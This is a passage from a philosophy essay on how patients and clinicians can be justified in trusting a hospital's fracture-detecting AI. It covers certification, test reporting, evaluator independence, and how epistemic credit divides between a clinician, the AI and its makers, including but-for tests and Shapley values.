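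Koskinen's point about choices between risks is harder to answer. Developers decide how to balance missed fractures against false alarms, and they can defend that decision. But the system may also have learned to miss more fractures in elderly patients, which nobody decided. The hospital can answer for such a pattern only after looking for it.

### Whether higher stakes demand more reliability

Koskinen asks who answers for errors, while Schmidt and Blatt ask how many are acceptable and argue that this depends on the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known example in which a driver sees long queues at her bank on a Friday, remembers that it opens on Saturdays and decides to come back the next day. If a late deposit would cost her a small fine, most people would say she knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, many would say she doesn't know until she has checked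 the current opening hours. The idea that practical stakes can affect knowledge or justification is called pragmatic encroachment.

Schmidt and Blatt conclude that when more is at stake, a process must succeed more often to count as reliable, and anyone who vouches for it must give more thorough reasons. They apply this to a robot that maps radiation for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory, where a false belief could endanger the officers and the public.

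Purists, who reject pragmatic encroachment, hold that justification depends only on matters that bear on whether a belief is true, and that stakes affect what people should do. Suppose two patients in the walk-in clinic rely on the AI's answer "no fracture", which is wrong for 5 patients in 860. One works at a desk, and the other leaves tomorrow to climb a mountain. A scan would settle the matter. On a common scale of harm, the time and trouble of a scan count as 1 unit for either patient, while an undetected fracture counts as 50 for the desk worker and 500 for the climber. Without a scan, the expected harm is about 0.3 units for the desk worker and 2.9 for the climber, so only the climber should have one. The purist reaches this advice using the same probability of a fracture for both patients.

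Purism is especially attractive for third parties, because one letter can reach a patient, an employer and an insurer whose stakes are very different. If stakes affect justification, the insurer might be justified in believing the letter when the patient is not. The patient could also lose his justification by booking a climbing trip, without learning anything new about his wrist. Defenders of encroachment can reply that it sounds odd to say "I know it isn't broken, but I had better have it scanned". That oddness is some evidence for their view, but it concerns claims to know, and a patient who speaks in probabilities avoids it.

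An assessor need not settle the dispute before reporting. If a report gives the rates of missed fractures and false alarms, each reader can apply a standard that suits their own stakes. Readers told only that the system is "reliable" can't see what standard someone else chose. Purists can also accept much of Schmidt and Blatt's second consequence as advice about how thoroughly to investigate before acting.

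### Certifying bodies

Most patients can't evaluate a test report, however complete it is. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think users and the public must usually depend on certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards under expert scrutiny. They add that trusting certifiers is reasonable mainly where people are free to expose misconduct.

A certifier needs what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model" of the system, which lists the main design choices, the components and how they interact, the problems the developers foresee and the measures they have taken. The certifier must also look at the users, because their training is part of the process that produces their beliefs. The robot's map, for example, covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could misjudge a laboratory with contaminated air.

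How much a certificate supports depends on how often the certifier rejects substandard systems. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 60 meet the standard. A careful certifier passes 95% of those 60 and 20% of the other 40, or 57 + 8 = 65 systems, so about 88% of the systems it certifies meet the standard. A lax certifier passes the same 57 but also 60% of the substandard systems, or 57 + 24 = 81 in total, of which about 70% meet the standard. If a certifier passes everything, the figure is 60%, the same as without certification. A patient who knows only that the fracture reader has a certificate can't tell which kind of certifier issued it.

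More endorsements don't always help either. If the hospital, the insurer and a professional society all recommend the system because of the same certificate, the patient has heard three recommendations based on one assessment.

### What a report must state

A test supports a third party's belief about one judgement only if he knows how often the tested procedure gives the right answer, that his clinician followed that procedure, and that his case is of a kind the test covered. Ferrario and colleagues offer a minimal 14-item checklist for reports on human-AI teams. The table lists its main items for assessing a judgement, with entries the invented hospital might write.

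| Item | Possible entry for the fracture reader | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Adult wrists on two named scanners; children go to a radiologist | Whether the test covered his case |
| Way of working | The clinician records her own reading, then sees the AI's answer; a colleague reviews disagreements | Whether his clinician followed the tested procedure |
| Users | Clinicians who have completed the hospital's training | Whether his clinician resembles those in the test |
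| Performance | Error rates for the clinician, the AI and the team | How often the team is right |
| Subgroups | The same rates by age group and scanner | Whether the average hides worse results for people like him |
| Uncertainty | Answers with low confidence scores go to a second reader | How firm this judgement is |
| Validity | Why the hospital's definition of a fracture and its labels suit the decision | What "right" means in the results |
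| Updates and monitoring | Software version, error tracking and events that require a new test | Whether the results still apply |

Other items, such as the cost of the clinicians' time, matter more to a manager than to a patient. The checklist has no separate entry for the size of the test or who ran it. A reader needs both, since a 92% success rate means little if the test used 25 images or if a vendor ran it on images it chose.

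Guidelines for clinical research call for some of the same information. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, researchers should report the version of the AI, the expertise its users need, how its output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of errors. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early clinical studies and includes human factors, such as how easily clinicians can use the system.

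Regulators have also recognised that testing the AI alone is not enough. In 2021, medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should emphasise the performance of the human-AI team over that of the model in isolation. This is sound guidance, but it isn't a requirement, so a patient can't infer from a device's approval that anyone measured a team like the one that treated him.

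### When a certificate lapses

A test result applies to a particular version of the system, kind of user and range of cases. It may no longer hold if one of them changes. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to specify in advance which changes require a new test.

A new version of an AI system can invalidate one claim and leave another intact. If an update raises the fracture reader's accuracy to 99% and Brook's habits stay the same, her team improves but falls behind the AI alone. A certificate that the team is right at least 90% of the time would still be correct, but a certificate that the team outperforms the AI would now be false.

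The hospital can quickly gauge an update's effect by running both versions on stored images. Suppose their answers differ on 20 of 1,000 images. If the clinicians would respond to the other 980 answers as before, the team's accuracy on the 1,000 images can change by at most 2 percentage points. But clinicians who hear that the system has improved may start to overrule it less, so a small difference between versions is not enough reason to skip a new test of the team.

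Changes among users are easier to overlook, because the software stays the same. If the hospital certified a team of clinicians like Brook and then hires an equal number like Adler, average accuracy falls to about 86%. Trained users can also lose skill over time, which is a reason for certificates to expire even when nothing obvious has changed.

A certificate can fail to cover one judgement while remaining valid for others. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory that compares recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Its software is reliable only under tested conditions, which include the length of the recording, the language and the absence of a strong voice disguise. If a call is too short, the examiner should decline to use the software's result. Similarly, a fracture clinic could decline to use its system's result for a child's X-ray if the system was tested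 only on adults.

Suppose the hospital installs an untested update without telling the patient, who still relies on last year's certificate. A simple reliabilist would say his justification depends on whether the updated team is in fact reliable. An internalist would say he may remain justified as long as he has no reason to suspect a change. Both can agree that learning of the update would give him an undercutting defeater, whose strength depends on how much the update could have changed. The hospital therefore owes its patients and referring doctors notice of such changes, as well as a new test.

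### The independence of outside evaluators

Developers know their systems best but gain from favourable results. An outside evaluator has less reason to exaggerate, though it often depends on the developer for access. In return, the developer may ask for a veto over publication, or for lesser powers such as redacting confidential details, delaying a report or limiting what the evaluator examines.

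A veto is the most serious of these, because a developer that controls publication can select the results. Suppose each evaluator is as accurate as the careful certifier above, and a developer can commission three reports and publish only a favourable one. If the evaluators reach their verdicts independently, about 49% of substandard systems will get at least one favourable report. About 75% of the systems with a favourable report will meet the standard, compared with 88% if each system were evaluated once and the developer could not suppress the result.

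The lesser powers call for different precautions. A reader can allow for a redaction if the report marks it and describes the kind of information missing. A delay matters more when developers release new versions often, because the report may appear when the version it describes is no longer in use. A restricted scope limits what readers can infer when a report does not mention a problem, because an evaluator that has not examined medical uses, for example, has no findings about them to publish.

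An evaluator working inside a developer's offices can't measure how often clinicians at a particular hospital correct the AI's mistakes or change its correct answers to wrong ones, even with full access and freedom to publish. The patient with the plaster cast also needs someone to have tested the team at his clinic, or a similar enough one, and published the result.

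## Whether the user, the machine or the team deserves credit

Even when a hospital has tested a human-AI team and published the results, it can be unclear whose ability explains a correct judgement. Suppose Dr Cole uses the 90% fracture reader in an emergency department where half of the X-rays show a fracture, as in the developers' test. She has read the test report and knows of no reason to doubt the system. The AI detects a real break in a patient's wrist and outputs "fracture". Cole writes "fracture" in the notes without looking at the image, so she doesn't use her own skill at reading X-rays. She is still right, and not by luck, because 90% of the AI's "fracture" outputs in this department are right.

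Many epistemologists think that a person knows something only if she deserves credit for getting it right. If that is true and Cole deserves no credit, she does not know that the wrist is broken.

### Knowledge as success through ability

Ernest Sosa compares believing with archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. If one gust blows a skilled archer's well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, so that it hits the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit thanks to the wind. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and Sosa holds that apt belief is knowledge.

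Read literally, Greco's condition that the person's reliable abilities be an important part of the explanation seems to count some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, someone sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind a rock. The person's eyesight is an important part of the explanation, yet the belief is true by luck. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases. Vaesen (2010), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, explains that Greco needs a stronger condition to exclude them, namely that the person's abilities be the *most salient* part of the explanation, the part that stands out.

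A theory of this kind would explain why lucky true beliefs are not knowledge. It would also explain why knowledge is worth more than a lucky true belief, because people generally value success through skill more than the same success through luck.

### Lackey's dilemma

In Lackey's *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know*, Morris arrives at Chicago's railway station and asks the first adult he sees for the way to the Sears Tower. The stranger, a lifelong resident of the city, correctly tells him that it is two blocks east. Lackey argues that Morris now knows where the tower is but does not deserve credit for it, because the stranger's familiarity with Chicago explains why his belief is true.

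Credit theorists then face a dilemma. If they require the believer's own abilities to be the main explanation, Morris knows nothing about the tower. Nor does a passenger know the name of the woman in the next seat after she introduces herself, or a pupil know the date of a war after a first history lesson. But if a small contribution is enough, people in Gettier cases also count as knowing. Lackey's example is Fiona, who looks at the only real barn in an area where farmers have put up barn fronts with nothing behind them. Many epistemologists deny that Fiona knows she is seeing a barn, yet her eyesight does far more to explain her true belief than Morris's choice of a passer-by does to explain his. Any standard low enough to count Morris as knowing therefore counts Fiona too.

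Wayne Riggs avoids the dilemma by denying that Morris knows, since believing whatever a random stranger says is "terrible epistemic practice". Greco answers that Morris knows only if he is good at telling reliable informants from unreliable ones, in which case he deserves credit for using that ability. Lackey agrees that Morris needs some such ability. He should not believe someone who is obviously drunk, or who says the tower is in France. But this ability doesn't explain how he got the right location, and nobody can tell by looking whether a sober, confident passer-by is mistaken.

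Sosa thinks Morris can share the credit, as a quarterback shares the credit for a touchdown pass with the teammate who catches it. Lackey replies with the example of Isabella, who spends three days on a long mathematical proof. One night her roommate secretly removes a negation sign from it, and the next night the roommate adds one somewhere else. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She deserves part of the credit, because she would not have reached it without her own careful work. But she does not know that the conclusion is true, so partial credit is not enough for knowledge.

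Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, defends a weaker credit theory taken from Duncan Pritchard. It requires a person's success to be creditable to her to a *significant* degree, even if someone else deserves as much credit. Palermos thinks that hearers like Morris meet this standard by picking a suitable informant and accepting the answer rationally. He offers two ways to deal with luck. The first is to require that ability explain why the belief is *true*, not merely why the person holds it. This excludes the hidden sheep case but not Isabella's, because her work helps explain why her conclusion is true. The second is to add a separate condition, such as safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Safety excludes Isabella's case, since her roommate could easily have made only one of the changes. Adding a condition is the better defence, but credit then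 no longer separates knowledge from luck by itself.

Cole has done more than Morris to earn credit, because she read a test report before relying on her source. Lackey allows that someone who researches a doctor's credentials may deserve some credit for the true beliefs she forms on that doctor's advice. But Cole, like Morris, relied on someone or something else to find the answer.

### The luggage inspector

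Vaesen raises a similar problem for people who use tools. In the example, Sissi has inspected luggage at an airport all her life. Dangerous objects are so rare that inspectors mostly stare at toothbrushes and laptops, and after half an hour their performance drops by almost 50%. So the airport installs scanners that occasionally add a false image of an illegal object. If Sissi clicks on a false image, a message appears telling her it was a test. If she clicks on an object and no message appears, the object is real. The false images keep her alert, and she spots a bomb that she would have missed on the old scanner.

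The argument runs as follows:

1. Sissi knows that there is a bomb in the suitcase.
2. With the old scanner and the same abilities, she would have believed that the suitcase was safe.
3. The design of the new scanner therefore explains why her belief is true instead of false.
4. That design, which her supervisor Joseph worked on, is more salient in the explanation than her own abilities.
5. So Sissi knows something without deserving the credit that Greco's theory requires.

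The scanner helps Sissi by design, unlike the gust of wind, so this is not a Gettier case. Vaesen compares her to Franz, a poor archer who hits the target by pressing a button on a bow that someone else has mounted and aimed. One objection is that Sissi had to learn new skills for the new scanner. Vaesen replies that nobody would explain the scanners' success by saying that inspectors had become better trained.

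The fourth step is open to challenge, because what stands out in an explanation depends on the comparison. The new scanner stands out when we ask why Sissi did better than she would have with the old one, but her attention and eyesight stand out when we ask why she did better than a colleague who was asleep at an identical scanner. Kelp (2011) makes this point in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology* and adds that it does not depend on tools. If Joseph had kept Sissi alert with a new drug, people discussing the drug would credit it, while people who took it for granted would credit her.

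This shift is still a problem for Greco, since whether Sissi knows about the bomb should not depend on what people are discussing. Kelp describes how Greco can respond by adopting Edward Craig's idea that people use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. Someone who asks whether Sissi knows what is in the suitcase wants to decide whether to take her word. For that purpose, it matters that she has a working system and uses it well, but not who designed it. Her abilities are therefore the salient part of the explanation whenever people are deciding whether she knows.

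Kelp prefers an answer based on Sosa's definition of an ability as a disposition that would make success highly likely in suitably normal conditions. When Sissi works with the new scanner, she has a disposition to form true beliefs about bombs, and her success manifests that disposition regardless of what anyone is discussing.

Pritchard responds to such cases by weakening the theory. He discusses Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what other people would remember. In Pritchard's version, Otto's wife sets up the notebook, teaches him to use it and helps maintain it. When Otto correctly believes that he has an appointment tomorrow, it is hard to say whether he deserves *most* of the credit, but he plausibly deserves a significant share. Pritchard therefore treats ability as one of several requirements for knowledge.

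These replies work well for Sissi, who looks at the picture and recognises the bomb, but less well for Cole. Even if we take the AI for granted, Cole's skill as a clinician does not stand out, because anyone who can read the word "fracture" would have reached the same conclusion. She is a good informant by Craig's test, but the screen is one too. On Kelp's account, she has a disposition to be right whenever she uses a working AI. But Franz has a disposition to hit the target whenever he presses the button, and that does not make him a good archer. It is unclear whether Cole meets Pritchard's standard, because that depends on whether choosing a tested system counts as a significant contribution to a diagnosis.

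### Possible holders of credit

If Cole deserves little credit for the diagnosis, Palermos would give the rest to the people who made the AI. He considers it a category mistake to credit the AI itself, because people give credit only to agents who act intentionally. Formula One similarly has separate championships for drivers and constructors, and the constructors' points go to the team that built the car. The fracture reader's makers include its engineers, the radiologists who labelled the training images and the many scientists whose work they relied on.

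The comparison works less well for a system that learns from examples. The engineers who design a telescope can explain why it shows a satellite in a certain place. The fracture reader's developers did not write the rule it used to recognise the break in this patient's wrist, and they may be unable to state it. They deserve credit for building and testing a system that is usually right across all its cases, but their credit for this diagnosis is indirect, like a coach's credit for a player's goal.

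Another possibility is that the AI becomes part of the user. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind hypothesis in 1998, which holds that tools such as a notebook used as memory can be part of a person's thinking. *What "extended me" knows* (2015) uses the term "extended knowers" for people whose intellectual abilities may depend on systems outside the brain and body. Palermos argues that credit theory doesn't require the relevant abilities to be inside the head, although most credit theorists assume they are. He counts a tool as part of a person's ability if the two continuously affect each other. For example, an astronomer moves a telescope and keeps adjusting its lenses in response to what she sees until she finds the satellite. The telescope explains why her belief is true, but she deserves significant credit for making it part of her way of observing.

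Cole does not meet this condition, because information passes only from the screen to her. A clinician comes much closer if she enlarges part of an image, runs the AI again, compares the result with her own reading, and has learned from follow-up scans where the system tends to fail.

The extended view also has trouble with tools that resemble people. Pritchard says a person deserves credit only if her belief is attributable to her ability and she takes responsibility for it. *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* argues that this condition becomes difficult to apply when the extension is another knowing agent. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* alludes to a story that illustrates the difficulty. The Roman philosopher Seneca mocked Sabinus, a rich man who bought slaves to memorise Homer and other poets, and believed that he knew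 whatever his household knew. If an AI is a knower, a user who claims its answers as her own achievement is in much the same position as Sabinus.

Perhaps the credit belongs to the team as a whole. Palermos discusses a proposal by Green that a person knows something only if the abilities behind her belief deserve most of the credit, no matter who has them. Palermos objects that this requires too little of the hearer. If the physicist Peter Higgs anonymously called someone ignorant of physics and announced that the Higgs boson exists, his abilities could earn the credit. But the hearer has done nothing to make sure the caller is reliable, and we would not say she knows that the boson exists.

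Greco asks more of the hearer. In his 2020 book on the transmission of knowledge, he holds that speaker and hearer act jointly, cooperating with a shared intention to pass the knowledge on. Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, replies that people often pass on knowledge without this shared intention. For example, a patient who overhears two doctors discussing his broken wrist can learn about it even though neither meant to tell him. A shared intention is even harder to find in Cole's case, since it is doubtful that the fracture reader intends anything.

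A less demanding kind of group credit requires only that people follow a common procedure, so whether it applies to Cole's answer depends on the hospital's policy. Suppose the hospital tested what happens when clinicians accept the AI's answers unchecked, found the results good and made unchecked acceptance its policy. Cole then did her part, and the hospital's competence in choosing and testing the procedure helps to explain why she was right. If the policy instead tells clinicians to read the image first, Cole skipped her part. Her answer is then correct because the AI is reliable, but it doesn't manifest the competence of the team that the hospital designed.

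It is also plausible that nobody deserves credit for the diagnosis. Greco contrasts success through ability with success through luck, but a correct answer from a reliable machine may come from neither. Cole did not find the break, the developers never saw this X-ray, and the AI may not be the kind of thing that can deserve credit. The developers still deserve credit for the system, and Cole perhaps deserves some for relying on a tested one.

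### Greco's four models

In a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Greco compared four models of how people come to know things from generative AI. The models treat the AI as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. They also fit the fracture reader, although it only classifies images. The table gives a natural reading of what each model requires and applies it to Cole.

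| Model | What the user needs | What the AI needs | Who deserves credit in Cole's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| External instrument | Skill in choosing the instrument, reading it and noticing faults | Reliable outputs, but no beliefs or intentions | Cole, a little, for relying on a tested system; its makers, indirectly |
| Artificial agent | Skill as a hearer, including alertness to reasons for doubt | A competence of its own that explains the answer, and enough agency to deserve credit | Mainly the AI, with Cole in Morris's position |
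| Extended agent | Continuous two-way use of the AI, and responsibility for the result | Reliability and responsiveness to what the user does, without being a separate knower | Not an extended Cole, because she has not made the AI part of her own ability |
| Group agent | Performance of her part in a common procedure | Performance of its part and, on stricter versions, a shared intention | The hospital's team, if unchecked acceptance is its tested procedure |

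The artificial agent model is the most controversial of the four. At the same conference, Yunlong Cao argued that experts can in principle verify any computer program by examining its steps, so the program explains the output and we don't need to attribute a mind to the computer. Even if Cao is right, the computer could still have a competence, because Sosa's definition requires only a disposition to succeed, which the fracture reader has.

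Ólafsson applies Sosa's framework to AI and sets a higher standard for knowledge. A narrow AI can be fully competent in one domain, such as finding fractures. A general AI would also be competent to assess its own competence, and Ólafsson argues that only such a system could earn even the lowest grade of credit that knowledge requires. By this standard, the fracture reader does not know that the wrist is broken, however accurate it is. A version that gave no answer when its calibrated confidence was low might have a modest competence to assess itself, although its designers would have chosen the cut-off.

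Greco suggested that a pluralistic approach might be best, with different models suiting different technologies. This is sensible, but how people work with a system matters as much as the technology. The same fracture reader is an instrument for Cole and might be part of an extended agent for the clinician who keeps adjusting the image and running the reader again. The group agent model fits better in a clinic where staff record their own readings first and a colleague reviews disagreements.

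### Full warrant without credit

Suppose an update makes the fracture reader 99% accurate on both broken and intact bones, and Cole keeps accepting its answers unchecked. A highly reliable process now produces her beliefs. If she has read the new test report and has no defeater, internalists and externalists can agree that she has about as much warrant as any clinician could hope for, but she still deserves no credit for finding the fracture.

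She can claim credit only for deciding sensibly what to rely on. A nurse called Dunn can't claim even that, because his manager told him to enter whatever the screen shows and he has never seen a test report. Process reliabilists can count his belief as warranted, as can anyone who thinks he may take his manager's word that the system works. But he only reads a word and follows an instruction. A credit theorist could insist that this is an exercise of ability and deserves a little credit, but then almost every belief would earn credit.

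Warrant therefore does not require credit for the result. This is compatible with credit theories, which are theories of knowledge. The objection to them is that Cole and Dunn also seem to *know* that the wrist is broken.

One response is to deny that they know. Nikolaj Pedersen argued at the UC Irvine conference that many true beliefs based on AI fall short of knowledge because they are not safe. Changing a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give a badly wrong answer, so a belief based on the right answer could easily have been false. How far this applies to Cole depends on how easily such changes could happen in her department. An attacker can construct a pattern of pixels that a scanner would almost never produce by chance. Pedersen's argument rests on safety rather than credit. If Cole lacked knowledge simply because she deserved too little credit,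 so would most patients who believe what their doctors tell them.

Credit theorists who accept that Cole and Dunn know have to weaken their theory. Vaesen suggests that the person's abilities being an important part of the explanation might still be necessary for knowledge, but not sufficient. Even this weaker requirement may exclude Dunn. For beliefs based on testimony, Ólafsson requires only that someone in the chain deserve credit for a basic achievement, which can fall short of knowledge. If the AI learned to recognise the break from labelled images, the radiologists who labelled them are good candidates for that credit. If it picked up a sign of fracture that no radiologist had noticed, the achievement would have to belong to its developers or to the AI itself.

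An example that Vaesen takes from Pritchard suggests why such a link is necessary. Ferdinand regularly reads a thermometer that, unknown to him, is broken and fluctuates at random. A hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match the reading. Ferdinand's beliefs are always true, yet he does not seem to know the temperature. Credit theorists say this is because his abilities are not what makes his beliefs true. But Dunn's abilities contribute no more than Ferdinand's, and Dunn's belief looks much more like knowledge. The difference is that the AI's answer depends on the state of the bone, while the thermometer's reading does not depend on the temperature. So knowledge seems to need a source that responds to the facts, but that ability need not be the believer's own.

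If credit theorists accepted this, they would lose their explanation of why knowledge is valuable. If the ability belongs to someone or something else, Dunn's knowledge is not a success through his own skill, so it must be better than a lucky guess for some other reason. One such reason is that his source will probably be right about the next patient too.

The patient loses nothing if Cole deserves no credit, since his reason to keep the plaster on is as good as her warrant. Credit matters more to the hospital when it decides whether she can cover a night shift while the AI is down for maintenance. Her notes may contain hundreds of correct diagnoses, but they are not evidence that she can read an X-ray.

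## How to divide credit for a correct joint judgement

Cole's notes record only her final answers, so they don't show which diagnoses she could have made without the AI. To divide credit, a hospital also needs to record, for each X-ray, what the clinician concluded before she saw the AI's answer and what the AI answered without seeing her conclusion. The AI must not see her conclusion because an AI that sees a clinician's diagnoses tends to repeat them, as Everett and colleagues found.

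### Single cases and the but-for test

Lawyers often use a but-for test, which asks whether a harm would have happened without what someone did. An assessor can apply the same test to a success, where a partner passes if the final answer would have been wrong without that partner. Suppose that without the AI, the clinician would have kept her first conclusion, and that without the clinician, the hospital would have used the AI's answer.

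Working alone, Brook is right on 80% of X-rays and the AI on 90%. Together, they are right on 91.2%. If their errors are independent, Brook's 912 correct final answers in 1,000 could arise as follows.

| First answers | X-rays | Correct final answers | Wrong without Brook? | Wrong without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 720 | No | No |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 162 | No | Yes |
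| Only Brook right | 80 | 28 | Yes | No |
| Both wrong | 20 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

In 162 cases, Brook sensibly gave up a wrong reading. She gets no credit for this under the test, because the hospital would have had the right answer from the AI anyway. In 28 cases, she kept her own reading although the AI contradicted it, and only she passes. In the last 2 cases, both partners began with "no fracture", but the AI also reported low confidence, which made Brook look again and find a crack. Both pass because neither would have reached the right answer alone.

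When the person and the AI system were both right at first, neither passes the test, so neither gets credit for 720 of the team's 912 correct answers (79%).

A similar problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who set a fire can argue that the house would have burned anyway. American courts have generally rejected this defence, and in 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright defended a test that explains why. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. Brook's correct reading and her habit of keeping a reading that the AI doesn't contradict were together enough for a correct answer, and the habit alone would not have been. The AI's reading was part of a similar set, so both readings count as causes, but Wright's test doesn't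 determine each one's share of the credit.

In those 720 cases, Brook also adds warrant, which neither test measures. The patient gets the same diagnosis the AI alone would have given, but her independent agreement raises the chance that it is right from 90% to 97.3%.

The but-for test can also credit luck. If Brook had tossed a coin for one of the 28 X-rays that only she got right, she would still have made the difference, but without using any ability. The test's result also depends on what would have replaced her. If the hospital would have called another clinician instead of using the AI's answer, some of those 28 diagnoses would have been correct without Brook.

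The last column of the table would be blank for Cole, who copies the AI without looking at the X-rays. Suppose she too can read 80% of X-rays correctly, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would then have got 720 of the AI's 900 correct answers by herself, so the AI made the difference in the other 180. Nobody can say which 180, because she never recorded her own readings.

### Long-run shares and the Shapley value

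A hospital may care less about single X-rays than about how much each partner contributes over a year. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general way to divide what a group produces among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount that member adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined.

With two partners there are only two orders. Write v for accuracy, so that v(H) is the human's accuracy alone, v(A) the AI's, v(HA) the team's, and v(0) the accuracy with neither of them. The shares are

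human = ½[v(H) − v(0)] + ½[v(HA) − v(A)]

AI = ½[v(A) − v(0)] + ½[v(HA) − v(H)]

On the developers' images, half of which show a fracture, guessing is right half the time, so v(0) = 0.50. For Brook's team:

1. If Brook joins first, she raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80, a gain of 0.30. The AI then raises it to 0.912, a gain of 0.112.
2. If the AI joins first, it raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. Brook then adds 0.012.
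3. Brook's share is the average of 0.30 and 0.012, which is 0.156.
4. The AI's share is the average of 0.112 and 0.40, which is 0.256.

The shares add up to 0.412, exactly the team's improvement on guessing.

The method has a strong mathematical justification because it is the only rule that meets these four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and each member's share for two tasks combined is the sum of their shares for each task.

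Adler's team is right only 80.5% of the time. Her share is ½(0.30) + ½(0.805 − 0.90) = 0.1025, and the AI's is ½(0.40) + ½(0.805 − 0.80) = 0.2025. Adler gets a positive share although the AI would do much better without her. This is because half the weight goes to the case where she joins first and improves on guessing, which matters little to a hospital that already has the AI. Her share would be negative only if the team's accuracy fell below 60%.

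Adler's mistakes also lower the AI's share of the credit. With two partners, the difference between their shares always equals the difference between their accuracies when each works alone, which is 0.10 here. The partners therefore split equally any gain or loss from the way they work together. Adler's team is 0.107 less accurate than Brook's, so Adler and the AI each receive 0.0535 less than Brook and the AI do, even though the AI gave both clinicians the same answers.

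Cole's share is stranger still.

| User | Team accuracy | User's Shapley value | AI's Shapley value | Change when the user joins the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook | 0.912 | 0.156 | 0.256 | +0.012 |
| Cole, who copies | 0.900 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Adler | 0.805 | 0.1025 | 0.2025 | −0.095 |

The Shapley value reflects what people could do alone as well as what they do in the team, so Cole receives almost as much as Brook for skill she doesn't use. Dunn, the nurse who copies the screen all day just as Cole does, would receive nothing if he could only guess without the AI.

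We can calculate Brook's share for each X-ray by counting a right answer as 1, a wrong one as 0 and a guess as 0.5. If both partners and the team are right, her share is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and so is the AI's. Her shares from the 720 cases of this kind add up to 180 points, and the other 280 X-rays reduce her total to 156. Her Shapley credit therefore comes mainly from cases in which she gets no credit under the but-for test.

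The shares also depend on the baseline. If the hospital counts having no reader as zero accuracy instead of 50%, Brook's part of the total rises from 38% to 45%. In the walk-in clinic, always answering "no fracture" is right 95% of the time. With that as the baseline and the other accuracies unchanged, Brook's share is −0.069 and the AI's is 0.031. This doesn't mean the clinic should stop reading X-rays, because accuracy treats a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad. The clinic should choose a measure that gives missed fractures more weight before it divides the credit.

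The Shapley value suits people who have to split a joint payment and could each have worked alone, but it is a poor guide to staffing. The hospital needs the −0.095 in the last column to decide whether Adler should keep overruling the AI, and it needs Cole's accuracy when she works alone to decide about her night shift. Neither figure determines who deserves epistemic credit for a particular diagnosis.

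### How people assign credit and blame

Suppose Cole copies a wrong answer and sends home a patient with a broken hip. Most people would blame her for not looking at the image, but would give her little praise for copying a right answer. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that this pattern is a general consequence of using generative AI. A user who puts in little skill or effort can't claim full credit for a good result, but can still be responsible for a bad one, for instance by failing to check it.

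Cole can deserve blame without ever deserving credit, because carelessness is enough for blame, while credit requires that a person's ability explain the success. This asymmetry is weaker for Brook, who examines every image and so has a claim to credit when she corrects the AI.

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a beneficial or a harmful piece of content. The person had used a standard language model, a model personalised by training on their own earlier work, or no AI.

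Participants generally gave more credit for beneficial content to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one. The kind of model made no significant difference to how much they blamed users for harmful content, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed people who had used either model more than people who had used none.

The credit result fits the idea that credit follows ability, since a personalised model draws on skill that its user showed earlier. By the same reasoning, a clinician who had labelled thousands of the fracture reader's training images would deserve some credit for its successes, even when she only copied its answer. But that credit would be for her past work and would not be evidence that she can still read an X-ray.

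He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers about how much credit an AI or human partner should get for contributing to a piece of writing. They varied the kind of contribution, its size and who had taken the initiative, and all three affected how much credit people gave. Participants consistently gave an AI less credit than a human for an equivalent contribution, but they also thought it important to disclose that an AI had been involved.

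This breaks the Shapley condition that equal contributors get equal shares, but it may not be a mistake. Someone who agrees with Palermos that only intentional agents deserve credit will think the AI contributed but that the praise should go to someone else. Participants may also have used credit to mean a reward, which is of no use to a machine, or may have undervalued the AI's work. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Both studies concern written content, where style and originality matter, so people might divide credit differently for a diagnosis that is either right or wrong.

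### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Warrant and credit are easier to separate in several 2026 disputes in mathematics than they are in medicine. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People can still disagree about who deserves credit for a proof checked this way, even when there is little doubt that the theorem follows.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem, with a $1 million prize, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

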